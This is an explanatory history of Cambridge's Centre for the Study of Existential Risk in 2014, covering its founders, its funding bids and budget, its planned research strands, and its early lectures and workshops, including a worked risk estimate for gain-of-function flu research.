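# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2014

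## What was CSER, and what did it have at the start of 2014?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is an academic centre at Cambridge University in England. Its staff study threats to the survival of humanity, chiefly those from new technologies and human pressure on the planet, and look for ways to reduce them. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started work only in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. Throughout 2014, CSER had a host university and famous supporters but was still trying to become a working research centre.

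### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its future potential. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became CSER's executive director in 2014, explained the term in an interview from about 2017 for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, by then one of the centre's funders. He gave a natural example, an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and a man-made one, a nuclear war that damaged the planet so badly that the survivors would struggle to rebuild civilisation. The definition closely follows one that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002.

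In the same series of interviews, Price used an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why such risks deserve separate attention. He compared a disease that kills 98 per cent of people with one that kills everybody. The second kills only two per cent more of the population, but it also prevents every later generation from existing, possibly many billions of people. Price did not conclude that researchers should work only on extinction, because disasters that fall just short of it raise much the same practical questions, and a sharp boundary would discourage people from working across it.

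In the centre's early days, its founders used "existential risk" more narrowly. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay, limited the term roughly to catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology. He granted that asteroids and extreme volcanic eruptions could also wipe out humanity, but scientists had studied those comparatively well, and he thought them arguably minor next to the technological risks, where most of the uncertainty lay.

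### Three founders, three sets of worries

Price and Tallinn met in Copenhagen in 2011, when they shared a taxi to a conference dinner. Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build the internet telephone service Skype, told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously. Tallinn said that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price already knew the idea, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all anyone with a successful career in software.

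Price also knew Rees, who was then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and a former President of the Royal Society. Rees had written about catastrophic risk in *Our Final Century* (2003). Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Tallinn and Rees and their circles. According to *CSER*, by the journalist Hebden (2015), Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet, and they agreed at that meeting to establish the centre.

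The three founders wanted somewhat different things from the centre. Tallinn was concerned about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He had become interested in it in 2007 through the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in California. In Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile from winter 2018, Tallinn described the centre's other subjects as "gateway drugs". Worry about a widely accepted threat such as climate change might bring people in, and he hoped they would stay because of the danger from AI. He said this years after the founding, so it is uncertain evidence of what he told the other two founders in 2012.

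In a 2015 interview with Scientific American, *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, Rees said that "bioerror and bioterror" were his greatest personal worry for the next 10 to 20 years. He expected that somebody somewhere would do whatever biotechnology made possible, and that regulations would be as hard to enforce as drug laws. He wanted CSER to produce a firmer consensus about which risks were real, at a time when experts disagreed widely about both probabilities and consequences. Hebden credits Rees's influence for the breadth of the centre's early agenda, which soon included synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

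Price claimed no expertise in any of these fields, and had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi. His own argument about AI had three steps:

- The level of human intelligence is an accident of biology. Evolution had to fit the brain through a birth canal and run it on a limited supply of energy.
- That intelligence, accident or not, is what has let humans dominate their environment.
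- Technology is likely to get round the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that do the same things faster and better.

If that happens, Price wrote, he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humans would come through in reasonable shape. He acknowledged that critics contest the third step most. He responded by considering what machines could do, setting aside whether they would truly be intelligent. A machine that cannot write philosophy, he argued, might still control the environment more effectively than people do.

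Price wanted Cambridge to give the subject respectability. It sounded like science fiction, and he argued that if some of the risks were real, it would be an additional danger for scholars to ignore them merely because they seemed far-fetched. A broad centre suited all three founders, though Rees saw the work on biology as a main purpose, while Tallinn later said that for him it was partly a way of leading people to AI.

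### The announcement came first

Price dates the start of CSER, "at least online", to the launch of its website in June 2012. The plan may have become public earlier, since a user of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, recalled an announcement there in April.

The University of Cambridge published its own announcement of CSER in November 2012, saying that three people had come together "to propose a new centre" on technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks. Newspapers and broadcasters picked it up within days. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a LessWrong discussion from that week, one user reported 119 sources on Google News. Another found that, of 16 stories, eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and 11 mentioned the films in their text. Only the New Scientist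 story had no *Terminator* picture and mentioned neither the films' star nor HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at Oxford, joined the same discussion and wrote that he had no official part in CSER. (Hebden says he came on board that month, which his own comment contradicts.) He described the publicity as a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" campaign. He explained that the centre had published nothing because, in a practical sense, it did not yet exist. Its founders had no staff, premises or long-term money, and were still gathering seed funding, the small early donations that pay for setting up an organisation before it wins research grants.

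Nine months passed before the centre had a formal home. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, told LessWrong readers that he was now its acting academic manager. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) would host CSER and support it logistically, and the university's Centre for Science and Policy would help it reach policymakers. He admitted that progress had been slow because none of the founders could work on the project full-time. Hosting gave CSER a place in the university's administration, but as late as April 2015 Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there" as a physical site.

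### Why Oxford helped Cambridge

Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a multidisciplinary group at Oxford that Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, after what FHI described as growing "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy.

Price approached FHI soon after the November announcement and proposed that the two groups apply together for academic grants to fund CSER's own research programmes and joint work with FHI. They submitted their first bid, led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, to the European Research Council in January 2013. It reached a late stage but failed.

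FHI's staff had experienced this difficulty themselves. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving FHI researcher, explains in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders prefer work with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious place in one discipline. FHI began with none of these. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills.

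FHI treated the creation of CSER as one of its highest priorities, even though a second centre might compete with it for scarce money. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh gave three reasons: CSER's research would be valuable in itself, a high-profile centre at Cambridge would raise the reputation of the whole field, and scholars as eminent as Rees and Price could influence policy and public opinion. The last two concern standing, which a young field without a discipline lacked. The reasons also fit Sandberg's account of FHI's general strategy, in which founding new organisations was an ordinary step in building a field.

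### The advisory board

The founders used their board of advisers for the same purpose. Price told Hebden they had deliberately filled it with extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness" about the risks. He seems to have had reason to expect that perception, given the *Terminator* pictures.

By August 2013 the board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. It is less certain when three other well-known members joined. A notice of 6 May 2014 from the University of Cambridge (2014) lists the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as members, so both had joined by then, though not necessarily by January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed Russell and the ethicist Peter Singer together in an undated notice, so Singer probably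 also joined before May 2014. Russell was to advise "CSER's research team" on the safe development of advanced AI, according to the undated notice, but if it dates from early 2014, CSER did not yet have a research team.

### What the centre had in January 2014

In a comment on the August 2013 update, a LessWrong user found it strange that the organisers could not give some of their own money or work as volunteers. The user complained that they and other organisations in the field spent more effort fighting for funds than working against the risks, and said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had done the most notable work without any visible funding.

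Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the founders were already giving both. Price and Rees were recruiting advisers, meeting funders, writing applications and dealing with the university. Tallinn had provided the seed funding and was even helping with the website, which Ó hÉigeartaigh meant to stop because it wasted Tallinn's time. Price and Rees were not rich enough to pay for a research centre, and Tallinn was also supporting FHI and Yudkowsky's institute in California. An organisation funded by respected academic bodies would also probably look more reputable than one funded mainly by its founders. The Oxford Martin School had funded Bostrom's work on existential risk.

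That rebuts the charge that the founders gave nothing. The complaint about fund-raising is harder to dismiss, because a year of grant-writing had not yet funded any researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that any new centre has to go through this stage, and that someone less eminent than the founders should do most of the legwork.

In January 2014 that person was Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, a former genomics researcher who still worked for FHI. CSER paid FHI for a fraction of his time, an arrangement he had expected to last six to twelve months. All three founders had other commitments. CRASSH provided the administrative home, and the advisory board provided names and advice. The centre's money was Tallinn's seed donation, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had set aside for lectures, workshops, publicity and the staff time needed to apply for grants. It had no research staff. The founders' notice for a free public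 lecture on 26 February, *Cambridge (England) lecture*, still described the establishment of CSER as unfinished.

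## Who ran the centre in 2014, and how did it try to pay for research?

Throughout 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh managed CSER from day to day and kept a post at FHI. His first priority at CSER was finding money for researchers, and he did not expect an answer to the centre's main funding application until November.

### A geneticist turned manager

Ó hÉigeartaigh studied genetics and statistics at Trinity College Dublin and wrote a doctorate there on the evolution of genomes. While running an arts organisation, he found that he was good at management. As he finished the doctorate, he had to choose between a postdoc, which is a fixed-term research job, and a job as project manager at FHI. He explained in *Bringing it all together* (2013), an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that he chose FHI because he believed in the work and could use both his research training and his management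 skills there.

He thought good research managers were scarce for two reasons. Few people could both manage a group and understand its research, which at FHI was often unconventional and needed careful explanation to outsiders. Universities also competed with business for these people, but academic salary scales were fixed, so a capable manager could usually earn more in a company. Someone who cared enough about the research to accept lower pay was therefore very valuable to an institute. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a manager who raises the output of ten researchers by an assumed 15 per cent each adds as much as one and a half extra researchers.

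FHI's own recruitment does not entirely fit his account. By April 2014 it had recently found two very good candidates for project management but could afford to hire only one, so in that case it lacked money rather than managers.

### Two posts at once

Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for both FHI and CSER for well over a year, although a LessWrong commenter wrote in 2015 that he had done good work at FHI "before moving across to found CSER".

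According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae*, he became project manager of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology in September 2011. Bostrom directed the programme, which shared premises with FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for CSER came about because Price approached FHI after the November 2012 announcement, and by his August 2013 update he was CSER's acting manager. In September 2013 he also took a more senior post at FHI, in effect as deputy director.

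In April 2014 he was moving from 30 per cent of his time on CSER to 80 per cent, or four days a week in Cambridge, and keeping the other 20 per cent for FHI. His CV gives October 2014 as the date he became CSER's executive director and April 2015 as the end of his FHI post. *Existential Risk*, which the University of Cambridge submitted to a national assessment of research, dates his employment at the university from April 2015. Oxford therefore probably still employed him during his first six months as executive director, with CSER paying for its share of his time.

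This arrangement gave CSER an experienced manager before it could afford a full-time one. It also meant Ó hÉigeartaigh was raising money for two institutions at once. On 24 April 2014 he described the needs of both to Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI who wanted to know how much more money each could use. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, Beckstead (2014) warned readers that he worked for FHI and was likely to ask the two centres easy questions, though he thought most of his questions were purely factual. That seems fair for the questions about sums of money, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's predictions, such as the "outsized impact" of one more project assistant, were part of an appeal to donors.

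### The applications that failed

In January 2013, CSER and FHI submitted a bid to the European Research Council, titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", to fund a five-year research programme. After the bid passed the first two rounds of assessment, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that success would allow CSER to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014. The council rejected the bid in the final round, around the beginning of 2014.

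He explained the rejection to LessWrong readers early in 2014. He wrote that reviewers had ranked the proposal very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. The proposal probably asked for about £5 million, since he told Beckstead that the work in a large recent application would cost that much.

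This explanation comes from an unsuccessful applicant, but a later decision by the same council is consistent with it. In August 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), the council awarded Bostrom a grant to study how humanity should prepare for speculative but potentially catastrophic threats. His project drew on established subjects such as decision theory and cost much less. The council was evidently willing to fund some work on catastrophic risk.

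Two smaller bids also failed:

- CSER applied to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in the autumn of 2013. Reviewers again ranked the proposal highly, and the council again declined to fund it.
- In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped a prospective postdoc to write a proposal on the extreme risks of sulphate aerosol geoengineering, a method of cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. CSER had the expertise to advise on policy but not on the technical modelling, so it arranged for a climate specialist to advise the candidate and for him to spend part of the project with the specialist's group in Germany. The funder turned it down.

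Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that several foundations might be more willing than the research councils to support this kind of programme, and that CSER could reuse material from the failed bids. He had hoped to approach foundations early in 2014. By late April CSER was preparing a £1.5 million application to "a major foundation", which he did not name, and planned to submit it in late May.

### The budget in April 2014

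Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead about three sources of money:

- Tallinn had given £60,000 in seed funding, and CSER had already spent some of it. Besides staff time and workshops, it covered the founders' travel, a little administrative help and the website.
- A further £24,000 allowed him to work more for CSER and move to Cambridge.
- CSER had recently secured a commitment of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last for three years.

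Together these come to £234,000, less than a sixth of what CSER was about to request from the foundation. FHI, a small institute, spent about £700,000 in one year.

Beckstead's notes do not name the donors of the second and third sums. In an undated notice that mentions the European rejection, and so must have come after it, CSER thanked two new supporters. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, an investment fund in New York. Their gifts would support workshops, lectures, publicity and further grant-writing over the coming year. The £24,000 had a similar use, but no source connects it to these gifts.

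Beckstead also asked what CSER would do with more money, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described three levels:

| Additional funding | What CSER would do with it |
|---|---|
| £60,000 to £100,000 | Top up the £50,000 a year to pay for one postdoc; hire an assistant project manager for a year; hold more workshops and meetings |
| £1.5 million to £2 million | Hire a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years |
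| About £5 million | Hire a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator |

The postdoc needed a top-up of £20,000 a year because employing a researcher costs much more than the salary. At FHI, one researcher cost about £55,000 a year in salary, national insurance, pension, office rent and bare essentials, or about £77,000 with travel, conferences and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time included. CSER's £50,000 was less than even the lower figure, and the top-up would have raised it to £70,000. CSER could not hire a postdoc until somebody gave the other £20,000.

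Small donations could also help CSER to win a large grant. A foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project had expressed interest, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to cover the other half of the first year's costs with seed funding and donations. If CSER wanted two postdocs at £70,000 each, for example, the foundation would pay £70,000, and CSER could cover the rest with the £50,000 commitment and £20,000 in new gifts. He thought this might be the most direct route to a full launch. It is unclear from Beckstead's notes whether this was the foundation that would receive the £1.5 million application.

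Ó hÉigeartaigh considered something close to the middle level important for getting the centre off the ground. He thought a single postdoc would be a poor test of the idea, but a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs would show whether it worked. He agreed with Beckstead that CSER needed to get going to keep its well-known supporters involved, though he said they understood that this would take time. He also expected a full-time director to be hard to find, and thought Price could probably do the job for the first three years.

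### The grants of 2015

In March 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, announced "considerable recent success" in raising money. His CV, which dates from after he left FHI, lists four grants:

- £1.8 million for *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*.
- £0.8 million for *Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk*, from several funders combined.
- £0.3 million for *Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment*.
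- £1 million for a research centre on AI policy, which CSER shared with Oxford.

Even without the shared grant, CSER now had £2.9 million, about twelve times the total of April 2014.

The largest grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the award as $2,744,668, for a project that Price directed from October 2015 to September 2018. Neither Templeton nor Ó hÉigeartaigh has said which application led to the award, so the fate of the May 2014 application is unknown. The award could have come from that application, since Templeton is a foundation, the project lasted three years as CSER had planned, and the award of about £1.8 million was not far from the £1.5 million in the application. However, CSER expected the result of the May application in November 2014, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that it secured its grant funding in 2015.

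In July 2015, the University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* that FHI and CSER would share a £1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn and others had founded in the Boston area in 2014. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, had supplied the money.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not name the funders of the £0.8 million project. One possible source was the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge body that helps pay researchers' salaries and normally requires them to raise at least as much from outside the university. The trust's *Annual Report* for July 2014 to June 2015 lists its research grants for that year, and none went to CSER or its host, CRASSH.

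The biggest sum that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to raise went to an institution separate from CSER, the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cambridge announced the £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, in December 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER, and Price became the new centre's director. The centre had ten years of funding and included partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

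### The first researchers

CSER opened its first recruitment round on 22 March, for up to four postdocs on the £0.8 million project (CSER 2015). *Postdoctoral researcher*, its advertisement for philosophers, listed work on further funding applications among the duties.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had blamed the European rejection on the lack of a traditional discipline, which also made the jobs hard to explain. A LessWrong user could not tell which fields CSER considered relevant, which journals its researchers would publish in or what jobs they could get afterwards. The user also pointed out that a postdoc normally works under a senior specialist in the same field, and that a new interdisciplinary centre might not have one. Price replied that CSER did not want to list every possible field, because applicants would have ideas that its staff had not considered. He expected most of the researchers to publish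 in their own disciplines' journals and return to careers in those disciplines. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that CSER could arrange outside supervisors, as it had for the geoengineering proposal.

CSER made three appointments in this round. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google as a postdoc in September 2015. Yang Liu, who worked on logic and decision theory, arrived from Columbia University in October, and Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in forecasting risks, was due in February 2016. If the European bid had succeeded, CSER might have had a full team about eighteen months before Avin arrived.

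CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) opened a second round of hiring in October, funded by the Templeton grant. By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI and was working full-time for CSER, which also had funding for half of Price's time as academic director. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reported that the centre had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016.

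One of the four new posts was for an academic project manager, much the same job he had taken at FHI in 2011. He called it CSER's biggest bottleneck. In the summer of 2016 the centre was still short of managers and administrators. He had given a different reason in 2013, but now he said that most of its grants did not allow it to hire such staff. These grants paid for research projects, mainly in philosophy and social science. They were also temporary, and he warned that without new money CSER's funding would end in September 2018.

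### From 2018 to the present

The Isaac Newton Trust helped CSER continue past that date by giving £668,145 over five years towards its salaries, according to the Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). Other donors provided matching money, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped in 2014. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes announced that this and other grants would support CSER from 2019 to 2024, and described the change as a move from a "start-up" to an established research group. Rhodes, who had joined in January 2016 and combined research on biological risks with project management, became executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and took charge of a joint AI programme with the Leverhulme Centre.

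The centre still depended on outside money to hire a director. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant to CSER and says the institute's support made a five-year director's post possible. Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023.

CSER is still active in 2026, as part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Its director is S. M. Amadae. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* described Amadae as the new director in May 2026, when the university helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons.

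## What did CSER plan to study, and what did it do before it had researchers?

In April 2014 CSER had a draft research proposal, according to Beckstead, but no researchers to carry it out. The centre does not appear to have published that proposal or any other research agenda dated 2014. The best evidence of its plans is the founders' statements to journalists and the 2015 job advertisements.

CSER's founders described its purpose in two ways. In *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview for the World Economic Forum's January meeting in Davos, Rees (2014) wanted leading scientists to draw up a "register of new risks" that might otherwise catch people unawares, as the financial crisis of 2008 had. Price was more ambitious, telling Hebden in 2015 that the overall goal was to write, metaphorically, a manual for managing such risks.

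In March 2015 CSER advertised three "shovel-ready" projects. The economist Partha Dasgupta would guide work on the ethics and evaluation of extreme risks, the conservation biologist William Sutherland on horizon scanning, and Robert Doubleday, with Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, on responsible innovation. Since the projects could start as soon as the money arrived, they probably resemble those in the 2014 proposal. A fourth strand, on the culture of science, first appears in the October 2015 advertisements.

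The project titles changed over the same period, from "A New Science of Existential Risk" for CSER's European bid to "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" and "Managing Extreme Technological Risk" in 2015. The later titles suggest a less finished science and more practical help. They also replace "existential" with "extreme technological", which excludes asteroids but includes catastrophes that some people would survive.

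Neither CSER nor its funders seem to have explained the new term publicly. CSER adopted it gradually. In September 2014 it used both terms to describe a workshop in Berlin, and in March 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh was still writing "extreme technological (and existential) risk". The underlying worry stayed the same. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes the project it funded as an effort to reduce the chance that technological success will wipe out the human species.

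### The four strands

**Evaluation.** A standard way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all seven billion people then alive comes to 7,000 expected deaths a year, which would justify heavy spending on prevention. If the true chance is one in a billion, the figure is seven. For a disaster that has never happened, there may be no data to show which estimate is closer. The size of the loss is also open to dispute, because it depends on whether to count people who would never be born.

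In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued from this arithmetic that the stakes are so large that even an extremely small risk can have an unacceptable expected cost, and that governments should be highly certain they have taken all reasonable precautions. They limited this to risks with some baseline of scientific plausibility, since otherwise anybody could demand money by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. CSER wanted philosophers and economists to study where cost-benefit analysis breaks down, what people owe to future generations, and how these risks compare in importance with other global priorities.

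**Horizon scanning** is a structured way of asking experts to identify and rank emerging threats and opportunities early. Rees explained the need for it with an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, hardly anybody had imagined people flying airliners into buildings, so nobody recognised a student's suspicious behaviour at a flying school as a warning.

Sutherland had run regular scans in conservation, where the method usually goes like this:

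1. The organisers bring together people from different fields. Each of them consults colleagues and submits a few little-known issues, with a short note on each.
2. Everyone receives the full list and scores each issue privately for novelty and importance.
3. The organisers drop the low-scoring issues and ask participants to check the evidence for the rest, including issues outside their own field.
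4. The group meets to discuss what remains.
5. Everyone scores the issues again in private, and the organisers publish those with the highest scores.

Private scoring makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the group. The University of Cambridge similarly describes CSER's later work with experts as a way to use their judgement where there is too little data for forecasting, while controlling for their biases.

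Horizon scanning can produce a list of things worth investigating, but the experts consulted may still forecast poorly. Beckstead and Ord discussed a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied. The median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" outcome on the scale of an existential catastrophe. A panel of about 20 leading researchers that met in 2009 was sceptical of such radical outcomes. Beckstead and Ord had limited confidence in both results, partly because experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in predicting its effects on society. They concluded that governments should include long-term AI risk in their own horizon scanning.

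**Responsible innovation.** Researchers in this strand would ask how the people who develop powerful technologies can become more aware of risk without being discouraged from innovating. They would study earlier attempts to govern technology and compare forms of regulation. The approach also involves bringing in outsiders early. Beckstead and Ord criticised the 2009 AI panel on this point because nobody worried about long-term risks had taken part and the panel had not explained why it rejected their concerns. Rees told Hebden that CSER wanted "more and better-directed technology".

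**The culture of science.** CSER hypothesised that science as currently practised is in some ways badly suited to managing extreme risks over the long term, and that small changes might help. It planned to study inductive risk, the idea that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. A researcher who waits for very strong evidence before calling an experiment dangerous avoids false alarms, but may miss a catastrophe. CSER also planned to examine the precautionary principle and the case for unconventional "breakout thinking". Adrian Currie, a philosopher who joined in 2016, later argued that research on existential risk needs a kind of creativity that most traditional sciences do not reward.

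### Why the plan covered biology and climate

All four strands dealt with methods, so CSER could apply them to any technology. Rees's examples in January 2014 were extreme climate change, cyber-attacks, lethal viruses made in a home laboratory, and AI smarter than people. He thought people focused too much on mid-range climate forecasts and should worry more about the smaller chance of extreme warming. Dasgupta's strand was meant to address this problem of small probabilities and huge losses.

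Beckstead and Ord gave a statistical reason for concentrating on risks that people create. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1-in-500 chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be less than 2 per cent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. No similar record exists for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI, because they are too new or do not yet exist.

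The choice of subjects also reflected who was advising the centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the later interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that Dasgupta and Sutherland had guided CSER on biodiversity loss, and that Rees had advised it on biological weapons. By spring 2015, the centre's list included AI, biotechnology, biodiversity loss and "extreme tail climate change", according to The National's *Real guardians of the galaxy*. Price told Hebden that CSER's European contacts seemed most interested in the biological risks.

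### A worked example: making flu transmissible

Biology also had a record of accidents from which to calculate risks, which AI lacked. At CSER's first monthly seminar, on 16 January 2015, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch spoke about experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. The US government had paused new funding for such work in October 2014.

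Hebden reports Lipsitch's estimate that a year of this research at one laboratory would cause at least 2,000 deaths. This is an expected value, an average over a very large number of laboratory-years. Nobody would die in nearly all of them, but in a very few a pandemic would kill millions.

The calculation comes from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They began with American high-containment laboratories that handle the most strictly regulated pathogens, where workers had caught 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. Working through their low and high assumptions gives these results:

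| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world's people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic, out of 7 billion people | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
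| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded their final range to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. They also put the death toll of the smallest pandemic at 2 million, which looks like a mistake. Their assumptions produce about 17 million, and 0.01 per cent of 2 million would be only 200 expected deaths rather than 2,000.

They listed reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because laboratories doing this work often take extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It may be too low because many countries have weaker safety standards than the United States, and because it leaves out every harm except death. The calculation also covers only accidents, not theft or deliberate misuse.

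Lipsitch told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate was off by a factor of 1,000. Dividing his range by 1,000 gives two to 1,400 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Few people would approve an ordinary experiment that killed two members of the public a year on average, but at that level, whether the research is justified depends heavily on its benefits. If it saved more than two lives a year, it would prevent more deaths than it caused on average.

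The actual disagreement was much wider than a factor of 1,000. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of these experiments, the virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own H5N1 work, and calculated one pandemic every 33 billion years. That is about three million times less often than Lipsitch's lower estimate. On Fouchier's figure, if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, the expected toll would be about one death every 20 years.

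A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was much closer to Lipsitch's estimate. It put the chance of an accidental pandemic from such research at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That range covers the whole United States, whereas Lipsitch's estimate was for a single laboratory. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, published in March 2026, cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016.

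Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and a co-author of the original H5N1 research, replied to Lipsitch at the seminar. He argued that the world needed to know which mutations matter and how well existing vaccines would work against them, and that the experiments could show this. Governments could then judge whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic, for instance by stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry in China.

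Lipsitch and Inglesby had already answered part of this in their paper. They compared the experiments with what the same money could achieve elsewhere in flu research and public health, and thought it hard to predict a strain's danger from a list of mutations. They had also seen no sign that the H5N1 results had changed any government's preparations. Smith's reply, as Hebden reports it, discussed the benefits of the research but did not estimate how many lives it might save, so nobody could compare those benefits with Lipsitch's figure of 2,000 deaths.

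Neither Smith nor Lipsitch was neutral, since Smith had worked on the disputed experiments and Lipsitch had helped found a group that campaigned for a formal assessment of their risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that people without a personal stake should direct that assessment.

### The public lecture and the Berlin workshop

In 2014, CSER mostly ran events and gave advice. It held its first public lecture, "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", on 26 February in Lady Mitchell Hall, Cambridge. All three founders spoke, and CSER (2014) reported an audience of over 300 students, professors and members of the public. The Cambridge branches of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, co-hosted the lecture.

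The largest event for officials was a workshop in Berlin on 19 September. It began when the German government's scientific attaché contacted CSER in October 2013. Price wrote for CSaP, the university's Centre for Science and Policy, that a key aim for 2014 was to build strong connections with policymakers and research networks across the European Union. Through one of CSaP's policy fellows, CSER gained the help of the British Foreign Office's Science and Innovation Network, which Price called vital.

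The German Foreign Office hosted the workshop together with the ministries responsible for science and defence. In a notice published the day before, CSER (2014) named ten participants from its own side:

- the three founders and Ó hÉigeartaigh;
- Bostrom and Sandberg from FHI;
- the AI researcher Stuart Russell;
- Sutherland and two other academics, Susan Owens and Tim Lewens.

CSER expected them to meet experts from German research bodies, including the Max Planck Society and the Robert Koch Institute, as well as officials from both countries and senior representatives of the Volkswagen Foundation. The programme covered AI, biotechnology and pathogen research, along with horizon scanning and ways to analyse unlikely disasters.

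The German government paid for the workshop, a meeting with three government ministries, and for the German participants' travel. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer and software engineer, paid for the CSER academics' flights and accommodation. CSER said the workshop could not have taken place without him.

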